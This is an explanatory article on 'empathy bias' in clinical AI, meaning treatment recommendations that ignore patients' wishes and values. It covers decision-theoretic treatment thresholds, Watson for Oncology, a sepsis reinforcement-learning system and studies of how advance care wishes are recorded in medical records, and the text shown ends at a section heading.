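# Empathy bias in clinical AI: patient preferences, end-of-life wishes and cultural values in treatment recommendations

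## What empathy bias means and the clinical terms it depends on

Empathy bias is a fault in clinical artificial intelligence in which a system recommends treatment without considering what the patient wants from it, because wishes and values are hard to turn into data. The ethics paper *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who would put up with severe discomfort from chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. We can imagine a second patient, Ruth, who has the same scan and prognosis but no such event to wait for, and who would rather spend her last months at home than gain a few more in and out of hospital. Chemotherapy is right for Alice, while Ruth is better served by palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than shrinking the tumour. A system whose only input is the scan has to recommend the same treatment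 to both women, so it will be wrong about one of them.

It will be right about the other by luck. Alice's wish is conditional, because she has no reason to bear chemotherapy if it would not keep her alive until the birth. So her doctor cannot settle the matter by finding out that the developers trained the system to maximise years of life. Such a system might still recommend palliative care for Alice if it estimated her survival to be poor enough, and the doctor could not tell whether that advice matched her wish or only came close to it.

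### Where the term comes from

The idea of empathy bias goes back to Dankwa-Mullan and Weeraratne (2022), *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies in Cancer Care*. Both worked at IBM Watson Health at the time, and they were writing about racial and social disparities in cancer care. They listed five sources of bias in medical AI: evidence (which research gets done, and on whom), expertise (what clinicians bring to the records they write), exclusion (who and what is missing from the data), environment (living conditions and exposures over a lifetime) and empathy, which they described as bias in "appropriately contextualizing data". Their remedy for empathy bias was "data empathy", meaning how far patients' values, preferences and own reports of their experience enter into care and decisions. They gave no scale for it, so it could not be used to rank systems. The five categories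 are also not clearly separated. For example, the paper discusses the omission of patients' needs, values and preferences under standards for data collection, alongside the recording of race and ethnicity, rather than under empathy.

Two years later, in *Health Equity and Ethical Considerations in Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Health*, Dankwa-Mullan (2024) named the fifth source empathy bias. She defined it as the challenge of building into AI systems the human experiences and subjective elements that are hard to quantify. She included in it AI's reliance on numerical data, the neglect of patients' preferences and circumstances, and the difficulty of using personal stories. She recommended that developers combine numbers with interviews, focus groups and patient narratives and involve patients in design, and that institutions set up ethics boards that include patient representatives.

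Both papers are conceptual, and neither tested a system or counted recommendations that went against a patient's wishes. The 2024 definition also has a gap, because it describes a challenge, which is not necessarily a bias. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, reduces the many definitions of bias to "a systematic error". On that reading, a system with no information about values is biased only if it leans in a particular direction. The oncology review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* cites work by Pergialiotis and colleagues that suggests such a lean. In that work, AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than teams of human specialists, who more often considered quality of life. But the lean may differ between models. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models the same two cases with no preference stated, and some were markedly more aggressive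 than others.

IBM's own Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for doctors, shows how values can be overlooked. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021; Dankwa-Mullan is also an author) compared Watson's options with the treatments clinicians at a Bangkok hospital had chosen. Watson's breast cancer module held 270 attributes. The paper's examples are all clinical, such as family history, other illnesses, tumour characteristics, earlier treatment and organ function, though the full set may include patient preferences. Watson and the hospital made the same choice in 166 of the 313 pairs of treatments. A panel of oncologists rated the other 147, counting a treatment as acceptable if it complied with the hospital's practices.

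One of those ratings concerns a 70-year-old with stage IV lung cancer. The hospital had given palliative radiation, while Watson's option was a drug combination that included chemotherapy. The panel called the hospital's choice unacceptable because it thought the patient should receive chemotherapy. The published entry gives the patient's disease, stage and age but not what the patient had asked for, so a reader cannot tell whether the clinician had undertreated the patient or followed the patient's wishes.

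The term "empathy bias" has hardly spread, and work from 2025 and 2026 on the same problem seems to use other words. Stier comes closest with "Personality Neglect Bias", the systematic disregard of a patient's psychology, habits and preferences, though he offers it as a warning and says he has no empirical evidence for it. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* uses "Value Preference Assumptions" for cases where evidence supports several options and the AI picks one without a transparent reason. Basu writes of a value sensitivity gap. Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, sorted 227 papers under 29 ethical issues, none of which was empathy bias. Their search ended in February 2024, before Dankwa-Mullan's commentary came out, so the absence is evidence only about the uptake of the 2022 paper. Far more of the papers raised bias and discrimination (80) than shared decision-making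 (17) or cultural diversity (13).

### Three claims under one name

Suppose an AI system at Ruth's hospital recommends chemotherapy. At least three different things could have gone wrong, and Dankwa-Mullan's wording covers all of them.

Perhaps Ruth told a nurse what she wanted and nobody wrote it down, in which case the claim is that patients' values are not recorded. Or the nurse may have recorded her wish in a free-text note, but the system accepts only laboratory values and diagnosis codes. The claim is then that values cannot be put into a form a system can use. Or perhaps a language model was given her wish in plain words, restated it, and still recommended chemotherapy. In that case, the claim is that the values are available but do not change the recommendation.

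Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the rest. A better model won't help if nobody asked Ruth what she wanted, and more interviews won't help if the model was given her wish but didn't use it.

The claim about form is now the most dated. Stier supports it with a passage from the computer ethicists Friedman and Nissenbaum, who wrote that one kind of technical bias arises "when we quantify the qualitative, discretize the continuous, or formalize the nonformal". That description fits the tools that Dankwa-Mullan and Weeraratne surveyed in June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT. Most of these classified tissue images or made predictions from genetic data, and they could not take a sentence about going home as input. A language model can take that sentence as written, but it is still difficult to determine how strong a preference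 is, such as how many weeks of life Ruth would give up for how much comfort. Recording Alice's wish as "prefers longer life" would also leave out the condition she set with "only if".

Basu's experiment bears on the remaining claim, that a model can acknowledge a patient's values without letting them affect its recommendation. The four models acknowledged the patient's stated values in every trial that included any, but their scores for how aggressively to treat changed by an average of about one point or less on a five-point scale. The experiment is a pilot, since it used two case descriptions and the models scored their own advice. It still shows that acknowledging a wish and acting on it need to be measured separately.

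Among the remedies Dankwa-Mullan proposes, interviews and narratives could help capture what goes unrecorded. Patient panels in design and patient members on ethics boards bring in the values of the people who serve on them. This may improve a system for patients in general, but it cannot supply Ruth's values. There is also little evidence yet on how well such measures work. The scoping review *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity* found that researchers mostly discuss remedies for bias as recommendations or future directions, and have rarely evaluated their effect on patients' power to take part in decisions.

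### Warmth and group fairness are different problems

The word "empathy" can lead readers to confuse empathy bias with how kind a chatbot sounds. AI does well on kindness of tone. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2023 and 2024, found higher empathy ratings for AI than for clinicians in 13 of 15 studies, by about two points on a ten-point scale in the pooled studies. The comparisons used written text and the old models ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, and the raters were proxies for the patients. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes an experiment in which clinicians judged answers to 195 questions from an online forum. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

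None of this affects whether the advice suits the patient. The Australian survey *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) showed people two summaries and found that their sense of empathy depended more on tone, narrative voice and word choice than on clinical content. A chatbot could console Ruth very well and still recommend chemotherapy. Warmth may make unsuitable advice harder to notice, because patients who feel heard have less reason to check whether what they said changed the advice.

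People also confuse empathy bias with unequal performance across demographic groups, which is the usual meaning of bias in medical AI. Dankwa-Mullan gives the standard example of commercial algorithms that used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients who were as ill as white ones. Correcting such an error can leave empathy bias in place, because a system could be equally accurate for every ethnic group, sex and income bracket and still ignore every patient's values. Basu writes that "demographics are not values", and his experiment varied what the patient wanted while keeping the patient the same. Stier also argues that a bias need not discriminate, since it may harm individual patients rather than a particular group.

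The two faults can overlap. If a system's default suits most patients but members of some minority more often want something else, ignoring patients' values will hurt that minority more. Guessing Ruth's values from her ethnicity would not solve this, because the system would then be stereotyping her instead of neglecting her values.

Psychologists also use the phrase in an older sense that is unrelated to treatment wishes. "Intergroup empathy bias", as in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, is the tendency to feel more for members of one's own group than for outsiders. Some research on language models uses this meaning. For example, *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B models predicted stronger emotions when the person perceiving and the person perceived shared a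 race, nationality or religion.

### The clinical vocabulary

Alice and Ruth face a preference-sensitive decision, a medical choice in which the best option depends on how the patient weighs the outcomes. Surgery for early breast cancer often involves such a decision, because removing the lump and adding radiotherapy gives about the same long-term survival as removing the breast, and women differ over which they would rather live with. Treating bacterial meningitis does not, because nearly everyone who understands the situation wants antibiotics at once. Diagnosis can be preference-sensitive too. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that deciding whether to follow up a doubtful scan means weighing the risk of an unnecessary procedure against the risk of missing a serious condition, and that patients weigh these differently. A recommendation on a preference-sensitive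 decision therefore depends on someone's values, either the patient's or those of whoever built the system.

Shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together by combining the medical evidence with what the patient values, is the accepted way to include patients' values in treatment decisions. It developed in opposition to paternalism, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines as doing what is in someone's best interests against that person's expressed preference. The same paper distinguishes three ways of dividing the work. In the informative model, the doctor supplies facts and the patient supplies values. In the interpretative model, the doctor also helps the patient find out what those values are, and in the deliberative model, the two reason about them together. The difference matters for AI because a system that takes a stated preference as input relies on the patient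 already having one, and many people newly diagnosed with cancer do not. Clinicians use the term goal-concordant care for treatment that matches the patient's stated goals.

All this assumes the patient can take part. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, which means being able to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. Clinicians presume that an adult has capacity unless there is good reason to think otherwise, and it can come and go. Because it depends on the decision, someone with moderate dementia may be able to name the daughter she trusts but not to weigh a course of chemotherapy. If Ruth has capacity, she may refuse treatment even if everyone around her thinks the refusal is foolish.

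A person can prepare for losing decision-making capacity with an advance directive, a document that states treatment wishes or names someone to decide. Advance care planning is the wider process, a series of conversations over months or years in which a person works out and records wishes for future care. A directive is one possible result. A directive signed at a lawyer's office without these conversations may be a poor guide to what the person wants.

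Code status is narrower than either. It is the order in a patient's record on whether to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. Without one, hospital staff will normally try. A clinician enters the order, ideally after talking with the patient. An order not to resuscitate covers only that event. Ruth could have such an order and still want antibiotics for pneumonia or surgery for a broken hip, so a system that treated her code status as a summary of her wishes would make a new mistake about what she wants.

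If Ruth loses capacity and her directive does not cover the situation, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide for her. She may have appointed one herself; if not, many American states set an order of priority among family members. The usual standard for surrogates in the United States is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Ruth's daughter may want her mother to have every possible treatment, but under this standard her own wish does not count, and she has to predict what Ruth would have chosen.

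Where nobody knows enough to make that prediction, the fallback is best interests, the course that would do the patient the most good overall. In England and Wales, by contrast, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the standard from the start, but whoever decides must consider what they can find out about the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Relatives there have a right to be heard where consulting them is practicable, but no automatic power to decide. Both systems centre on the individual patient, which reflects a value that some cultures and many families do not share.

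## The theoretical argument that every treatment recommendation contains a value judgement

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient has the disease. They risk treating healthy people unnecessarily or leaving sick people untreated. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, has a rule for when treating is worth the risk, but nobody can use it without first deciding how bad each mistake would be. The claim that every treatment recommendation contains a value judgement rests mainly on this fact.

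### The treatment threshold

Two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, brought the rule into medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The patient is either sick or healthy and the doctor either treats or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility U, a number for how good it is for the patient. If p is the probability of disease, the expected utility of each choice is:

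Treating: p × U(sick, treated) + (1 − p) × U(healthy, treated)

Not treating: p × U(sick, untreated) + (1 − p) × U(healthy, untreated)

Let B be the benefit of treating a sick person, meaning U(sick, treated) minus U(sick, untreated). Let H be the harm of treating a healthy one, meaning U(healthy, untreated) minus U(healthy, treated). Treating has the higher expected utility when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

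Treat if p > H / (H + B)

The rule depends only on the ratio of H to B, so a patient can use it without expressing either in years or money. B is the benefit minus the harm from side effects, since sick people suffer those too.

Suppose Nadia and Tom have the same spot on a lung scan and are alike in every clinical respect. A model puts the probability of cancer at 0.3 for each of them, and the treatment is surgery. Nadia would dislike a needless operation, but to her the benefit of removing a real cancer is nine times as large as that harm. Her threshold, the probability of cancer above which surgery is worthwhile, is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10, so she should have the operation. Tom looks after his disabled wife, and nobody could take over while he recovered. For him a needless operation would do as much harm as a useful one would do good. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50, so he should not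 have it. If the harm of a needless operation counts as 1, the expected gain from surgery is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for Nadia and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for Tom, and the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for both.

At a probability of 0.05 neither of them should have surgery, and at 0.6 both should. Their different values change the recommendation only when the probability is between 0.10 and 0.50. With bacterial meningitis, practically everyone's threshold for antibiotics is close to zero. The recommendation to treat still depends on a value judgement, but nearly all patients share it.

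More information can also settle the matter. For example, a biopsy might detect 90% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of people without cancer. A positive result would raise the probability of cancer from 0.3 to about 0.79, and both Nadia and Tom should have surgery. A negative result would lower it to about 0.05, and neither should. But a biopsy also has risks, and patients weigh those differently too. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) covers this case with two probability thresholds, one above which the test is worth doing and a higher one above which the doctor should skip the test and treat.

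Changing the weights can move the threshold a long way. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives example weights for how bad each of the four outcomes is: 95 for a disease that goes undetected, 15 for one that doctors detect and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for correctly leaving a healthy person alone. B is then 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. A patient who minded an unneeded intervention four times as much would have an H of 20 and a threshold of 20%.

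Djulbegovic and colleagues add a separate term for the patient's preference, which makes it easier to see which part of the calculation is medical. They apply it to people who have had a blood clot and are deciding whether to stay on blood thinners. The classic formula does not fit this case, because a new clot is both the disease and the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, and the formula would count it twice. Instead they derive a threshold for the risk of another clot:

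Threshold risk = V × h / r

Here h is the chance that the drug causes serious harm, r is the proportion of clots it prevents, and V is how bad the patient thinks that harm is compared with a clot. Trials can estimate h and r, but V has to come from the patient. If the drug prevents 80% of clots and causes a major bleed in 2% of people, someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take it when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%. For someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad, the threshold is 7.5%. Guidelines for these patients use cut-offs, commonly classing a five-year risk above 30% as high and a risk of 3% or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that it is not clear how these cut-offs were calculated.

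Doctors have not widely used the threshold model, partly because its thresholds are often far from the ones they act on. One explanation is that people do not simply maximise expected utility. A patient may, for example, care most about avoiding the worst case or about not regretting the choice later. This is a fair objection to the formula, but accounting for risk and regret would not make a recommendation value-free, because patients also differ in their attitudes to both.

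### What a fixed cut-off assumes

The formula also gives the ratio of H to B implied by a cut-off t. If a system recommends action whenever the probability is above t, its advice is right for patients whose ratio is t / (1 − t) and may be wrong for others.

Stanford HAI illustrates the usual design with an algorithm that recommends follow-up when the likelihood of cancer is above 80%. The figure is only an example, but this cut-off would suit someone who thought an unnecessary follow-up was four times as bad (0.8 / 0.2 = 4) as missing the chance to treat a cancer, and few patients think that. A programmer could easily pick 80% because it seems high enough, without noticing that it implies this trade-off.

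A cut-off chosen on statistical grounds still contains a value judgement, even if the developers never thought about values. Suppose they choose the cut-off for accuracy. If the probabilities are reliable, the system makes the fewest errors when it goes with whichever answer is more likely, which means a cut-off of 0.5. Counting errors this way treats a false alarm and a missed disease as equally bad. This happens to suit Tom, but at a probability of 0.3 the system would advise Nadia against an operation that she should have. The recommendation contains a value judgement in the sense that it is correct only for people who give the two errors certain weights.

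### A policy trained to keep patients alive

Some systems have no explicit cut-off. They learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, from the records of past patients. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but it is uncertain how much of each to give.

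The team divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described the patient's condition at each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. At every step the algorithm could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program finds the actions that bring the most reward. According to IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, the AI gained credits for patients who lived and lost credits for those who died. In the training data, "lived" meant being alive after 90 days.

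The learned policy had an estimated value of 84.5 on the team's scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment, in a separate set of 79,073 intensive care admissions. It generally used less fluid and more vasopressor. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the ones the algorithm would have chosen. This is limited evidence for the policy, because no doctor had followed the algorithm's advice, and the patients whose doses happened to match may have differed from the rest in other ways.

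Even with a better estimate, the reward would still depend only on whether the patient is alive on day 90. A patient who goes home would earn the same reward as one who survives on a ventilator with no prospect of leaving hospital. A death after weeks of escalating treatment would be penalised the same as a death in comfort that the patient had chosen. In the threshold formula, a harm counts towards H only if it kills, so the policy would favour any treatment that improves the odds of survival, however slightly, which would serve Ruth badly.

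Leaving values out of the reward can also distort the data. If doctors give lower doses to people who have asked for comfort care, and those people then die, the records will link low doses to death. Developers can exclude these patients from the training data, but then the algorithm learns nothing from the people whose wishes most affected their care.

This may not matter much for the AI Clinician's own task. Most people who reach intensive care with sepsis want to survive it, and few have views on the ratio of fluid to vasopressor. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) again write of "optimal treatment decisions" in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and "optimal" is a reasonable word for a patient who values survival above almost everything else. It is less reasonable if hospitals use the same kind of reward to decide whether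 someone should be in intensive care at all.

### McDougall and Di Nucci on Watson

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that Watson for Oncology's recommendations contained a value judgement. Watson sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ordered them by survival statistics. McDougall objected that the ranking served one goal, a longer life, whatever the patient wanted. She also objected that nothing in the system prompted doctors or patients to notice that a goal had been chosen, so they might think the computer had simply worked out the right answer. She thought a system like this could bring back the paternalism that medicine had spent decades moving away from.

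Even "survival" can mean more than one thing. Watson's figures were for disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. A drug can lengthen that time without lengthening life, and a patient might accept its side effects for one of these benefits but not the other. The ranking also depended partly on the people who trained the system. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, relay reports that Watson learned from hypothetical patients and from the recommendations of a few experts in each type of cancer.

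McDougall anticipated the reply that patients can bring in their values afterwards, when they discuss the list with a doctor. She answered that a patient's values should determine the order of the list, and that patients have a lesser role when they are asked to react to somebody else's order. She called for "value-flexible" design, in which the same system ranks the options differently for people with different goals. An existing method, value-sensitive design, already asked engineers to consider human values, but mostly values that a whole community shares. As a precedent, McDougall cited an urban planning simulation whose designers let each group of stakeholders say what mattered to them and then assessed the plans against those priorities.

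In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci objected that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, underestimates how far machine learning can personalise care, and fails to separate advice from decisions.

The point about machine learning doesn't affect the argument, because a cut-off on a printed chart would raise the same problem. On personalisation, Di Nucci comes close to conceding McDougall's case. He agrees that Watson must take patients' wishes into account and says that such systems are better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. He may be right about what such systems could do, but McDougall was criticising a product that did not take patients' wishes into account and asking for one that did.

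His distinction between advice and decisions is a more serious argument. He says Watson supplies evidence, and the doctor and patient then decide. In his view, patients' right to take part in the decision does not give them a say over the evidence. He adds that doctors have always offered options in some order, so any threat this poses to autonomy is not new. This would be a good defence of a system that only listed each treatment's survival figures and side effects. But Watson also ranked the treatments, and evidence alone cannot do that, because someone has to decide how much nausea is worth enduring for extra months of life.

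Di Nucci ends, however, by worrying that adding the patient's point of view to the calculation might make the advice opaque and "not purely medical". A ranking of treatments is never purely medical, but the concern about opacity is a good one. If a system combines Ruth's wishes and the trial data into a single score, her doctor cannot tell whether chemotherapy came second because it works badly or because she dislikes hospitals. It would be safer for the system to show its estimate of each treatment's effects separately from the weights it has applied.

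Neither of them had data on how Watson affected patients' choices. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring value-congruence, meaning how well a patient's choice fits their values. Researchers already measure this when they study patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. The same measure could show whether people choose more or less in line with their values when their doctor uses a system like Watson.

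### Who should set the threshold

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kathleen Creel, with two colleagues, addressed the practical question in a 2022 commentary on diagnostic AI. Stanford HAI's summary of their work compares three designs.

| Design | Who sets the threshold | What the doctor sees | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | The programmer | Only the recommendation | Ignores the patient's values and leaves out the doctor |
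| AI with the patient's threshold | The patient, through a questionnaire | A recommendation fitted to the patient | Leaves out the doctor's judgement |
| AI that reports a probability | The doctor, knowing the patient's wishes | The probability of disease | None; the team recommends this design |

The first design is the usual one, and the threshold formula is enough to show what is wrong with it. The second design does use the patient's values, but Birch and his co-authors object to it because no human checks the result. They consulted patient groups at Stanford and Washington University, who rejected designs that left the doctor out. This shows what those patients would accept, but not that leaving the doctor out would make their care worse. The commentary is more lenient than the three-way comparison suggests, since it accepts a threshold fitted to the patient as long as a clinician can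 overturn the recommendation.

There are practical reasons to want a person involved. A patient may have given cautious answers on the questionnaire but feel differently about this particular scan. The model's probability may also be wrong. If it reports a 30% chance of cancer for a group in which only 8% of people have it, it will recommend surgery for Nadia even though the true figure is below her threshold. Birch and his co-authors would prefer a system to report a range rather than a single number when the training data were small or unrepresentative.

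Giving the doctor a probability does not guarantee that the patient's values will affect the decision. A doctor who is short of time may apply a private rule of thumb, which is a fixed threshold that is harder to inspect than one in software. Some patients also have no preference or would rather not state one. Birch and his co-authors accept that these patients need a sensible default, which somebody has to choose.

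### How values enter before and after the threshold

A probability also contains value judgements. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, argue that values enter when developers choose the training data, when they build the model and when people use it. They begin with a much simpler tool than AI, the equation doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. The data came mostly from Black and white participants, so nobody knew how well the equation worked for many others. Its developers aimed for accuracy against a laboratory measurement, and doctors used the result to decide who could have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black. The adjustment brought the estimate closer to the laboratory measurement, but critics said it could delay transplants for Black patients. A national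 task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy with fairness.

In cancer screening, the choice of what to predict has a similar effect. A model can estimate the chance that a spot is cancer, or the chance that it is a cancer that will harm the patient within her lifetime. The second probability is lower, and may be much lower for an older patient. A patient who is told only the first may agree to treatment she does not need, even if the treatment threshold suits her.

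In a language model the threshold is even harder to find. The model first learns from a very large body of text, which its developers select and filter. People then write example answers, which the model learns to imitate, and they rank its outputs so that developers can train it further. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, thinks this feedback raises the deeper ethical question, because it teaches a system whose perspective to put first, which might be that of doctors, hospital administrators or insurers.

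The user's instructions can then shift the advice again. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy, short but not extremely so, who might receive growth hormone. His own hormone level peaked at 8 in a test, which is deficient by the United States cut-off of 10 but normal by the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries. Writing as his specialist, GPT-4 strongly recommended treatment and cited the boy's advanced bone age as a sign that time was running out. It refused to pay when writing as his insurer, citing the same bone age as a sign that he was growing normally.

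This shows only that a model can argue for different parties. The specialist's prompt asked for a letter seeking approval, so the prompt determined which side GPT-4 would take. A third prompt, for the boy's parents, told it to discourage him. Only the insurer's prompt left the answer open. To learn what values a model applies when nobody assigns it a role, researchers have to give it cases with no stated preference, as Basu did.

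Publishing the results of such tests would address part of McDougall's complaint by making a model's values visible, though the model would still apply the same values to everyone. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposed "Values In the Model" label, which would record how a system behaves on test cases where values affect the answer. A hospital could see, for example, that a model's answers match those of most insurers more often than those of most patients.

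### Whether a system needs experiences of its own

Some writers make a stronger claim, that an AI system could not use a patient's values properly even if it had them. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* (also titled *The Role of Sympathy in Critical Reasoning*) offers the fullest argument. Like the threshold formula, it starts from the premise that when the evidence is uncertain, a doctor has to judge how much a mistake would harm the patient's interests. According to the paper, this judgement requires empathy, which means imagining the patient's point of view and how it feels to have it. People do this by drawing on similar experiences of their own. AI systems, it argues, have never been afraid or hopeful, so they have no such experiences to draw on, and a written description of the patient's feelings would not make up for that. The paper concludes that doctors should use AI only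 for narrow diagnostic tasks and under close supervision, and that these limits are not a temporary precaution.

The paper's evidence is thin. Its main example of a system meant to handle patients' values is a 2022 prototype by Meier and colleagues, which used 20 parameters to give advice on ethical dilemmas. Critics doubted that it would work outside the cases it had learned from. This is weak evidence about language models that can read a patient's own account and answer questions about it. The paper also treats the restrictions on IDx-DR, a program that checks diabetics for one eye disease, as a sign of what AI lacks. But its developers built it to detect only that disease, which is enough to explain the restrictions. The paper acknowledges that it has not proved empathy to be the only route to this kind of understanding.

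In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, a newspaper article written with Ogan Gurel, Weinstein (2026) makes a similar claim. Both are physicians, and Weinstein also works for Microsoft. The question in their title is "What matters most to you?" They describe a retired teacher whose symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. The teacher most wanted to avoid a long recovery and be well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication suited that better. But they explain the error by saying that the AI "just didn't know what mattered", which is a lack of information that the doctors corrected by asking. Nothing in the story shows that the software would have erred if it had asked the same question.

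The rest of the argument holds without the stronger claim, because it needs only that the right recommendation depends on the ratio of H to B, that patients differ in this ratio, and that a system without the patient's ratio must use another one. A spreadsheet with no empathy will give Tom the right answer if he types in 1 to 1, while a very empathetic doctor may give him the wrong one if all she sees is "surgery recommended". The same reasoning applies to the empathy paper's best example, a cancer patient who might accept a high risk of dying within weeks of starting chemotherapy in return for a small chance of living much longer. A program that advised against chemotherapy because of the early risk would be wrong for that patient, but only because it used the wrong weights.

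Experience could matter in working out the ratio. Tom is unlikely to say "1 to 1" and more likely to say that he can't leave his wife, so somebody has to judge how strongly this counts against surgery. A person who has looked after a sick relative might judge this better than a machine could. Researchers can test this by comparing the guesses of doctors, relatives and models with what patients choose for themselves. Human empathy has known weaknesses here, since people empathise more readily with those who are close or similar to them. The paper's answer is that people have a duty to notice and correct for this, which is good advice but does not show how often they manage it.

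The paper also argues that a system without empathy would fail to notice when it ought to ask a patient about priorities. But such a system could use the threshold formula to decide when to ask. If studies of earlier patients found that most people's thresholds for lung surgery were between 0.10 and 0.50, for example, the system could ask whenever the probability of cancer was inside that range, as it was for Nadia and Tom. It would still miss a patient whose threshold was far outside the range, such as someone who would refuse surgery even if the cancer were certain.

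## Studies of medical records: how patients' wishes are stored and lost

If Ruth's record already states what she wants, a system does not need to ask her. Researchers, mostly in the United States, have found such wishes in the records of anywhere from 4% to 85% of patients, depending on which patients they studied and which parts of the record they searched.

### How often a record contains a wish

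The lowest figure comes from outpatient clinics at Stanford. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Low rates of structured advance care planning documentation in electronic health records*, looked for scanned directives, billing codes, named surrogates and other "structured" entries, which are stored in a standard place where a computer can check for them. Between 2012 and 2020, 4.2% of 187,690 patients aged 65 or over had such an entry. Only 0.1% of the entries named a surrogate. The share of visits with an entry was 46.6% in senior care but 1.2% in transplant outreach.

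The count left out the free text of doctors' notes, which holds 70–80% of the documentation of patients' wishes, according to an estimate cited by Wu and colleagues. Some of the other 96% of patients may therefore have told someone what they wanted. The 4.2% is closer to what a system would find if it could read only the standard fields.

*Forms or Free-Text?* (2023) compared free-text notes with scanned forms in the records of 435 cancer patients from three American health systems. Notes contained evidence of advance care planning for 54.7% of patients, and scanned forms for 42.9%. Of the patients with forms, 16.6% had only faulty ones, such as forms that were blank, incomplete or misfiled.

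Patients close to death are more likely to have conversations about their wishes on record, but these conversations come late. Auriemma, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes*, followed 109 patients admitted to three Philadelphia hospitals in 2019 whose predicted risk of dying within six months was at least 50%. Only 45% had a goals-of-care conversation recorded in the six months before admission, and 24% had none recorded during the study. *Harnessing Natural Language Processing and High-Dimensional Clinical Notes* (2025) reports conversations about goals for 85% of 4,341 patients with advanced illness, and about choosing a surrogate for 60%. But the first recorded conversation about goals came a median of 28 days before death, and the first about a surrogate a median of 8 days before. For most of these patients, a system advising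 on chemotherapy three months before death would have found neither conversation on record.

Some patients are more likely than others to have no record. In Philadelphia, 82% of patients on medical services had a documented conversation, compared with 47% on surgical ones. None of the patients without a conversation had a palliative care referral. *Telemedicine-based serious illness conversations, healthcare utilization, and end of life care* covers 634 video or phone visits by Americans with metastatic lung cancer in 2020. Clinicians documented some part of a serious-illness conversation in 29.7% of them. The odds of documentation were 2.2 times as high for men as for women, 1.8 times as high for patients aged 70 or over, and 1.7 times as high when family was present. Wu and colleagues had no data on race or language, so they could not test whether either affected documentation at Stanford.

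A patient's wish can be missing from the record because nobody discussed it or because nobody entered it, as Gonzales, Safabakhsh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Successful Strategies for Operationalizing Goals-of-Care Documentation*. Intensive care often begins in an emergency, before staff have time to ask what the patient wants, and the clinical ethicist Sederstrom (2026) says in *Ethically Sound Care Starts Before the ICU* that families frequently don't know either. At Providence, an American hospital group, clinicians complained that they held these conversations all the time but got no credit unless they used the official template, and one told the project team, "I hate using checkboxes." Software can help when a conversation is buried in notes but not when it never took place, which is one reason some researchers have turned to patients' emails and social media posts.

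The notes that do exist are often incomplete. Greene, Broadwater and colleagues (2025) checked for eight components in the goals-of-care notes of patients who died with cancer at one American centre between 2018 and 2022. In a poster on the project, LeBlanc, Ma and colleagues report that 75.0% of the notes documented the family's involvement, 21.1% the patient's fears, and 5.4% all eight components. A system reading an incomplete note might learn that Ruth's daughter was in the room, but not that Ruth is afraid of dying in hospital.

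### How software finds the passages

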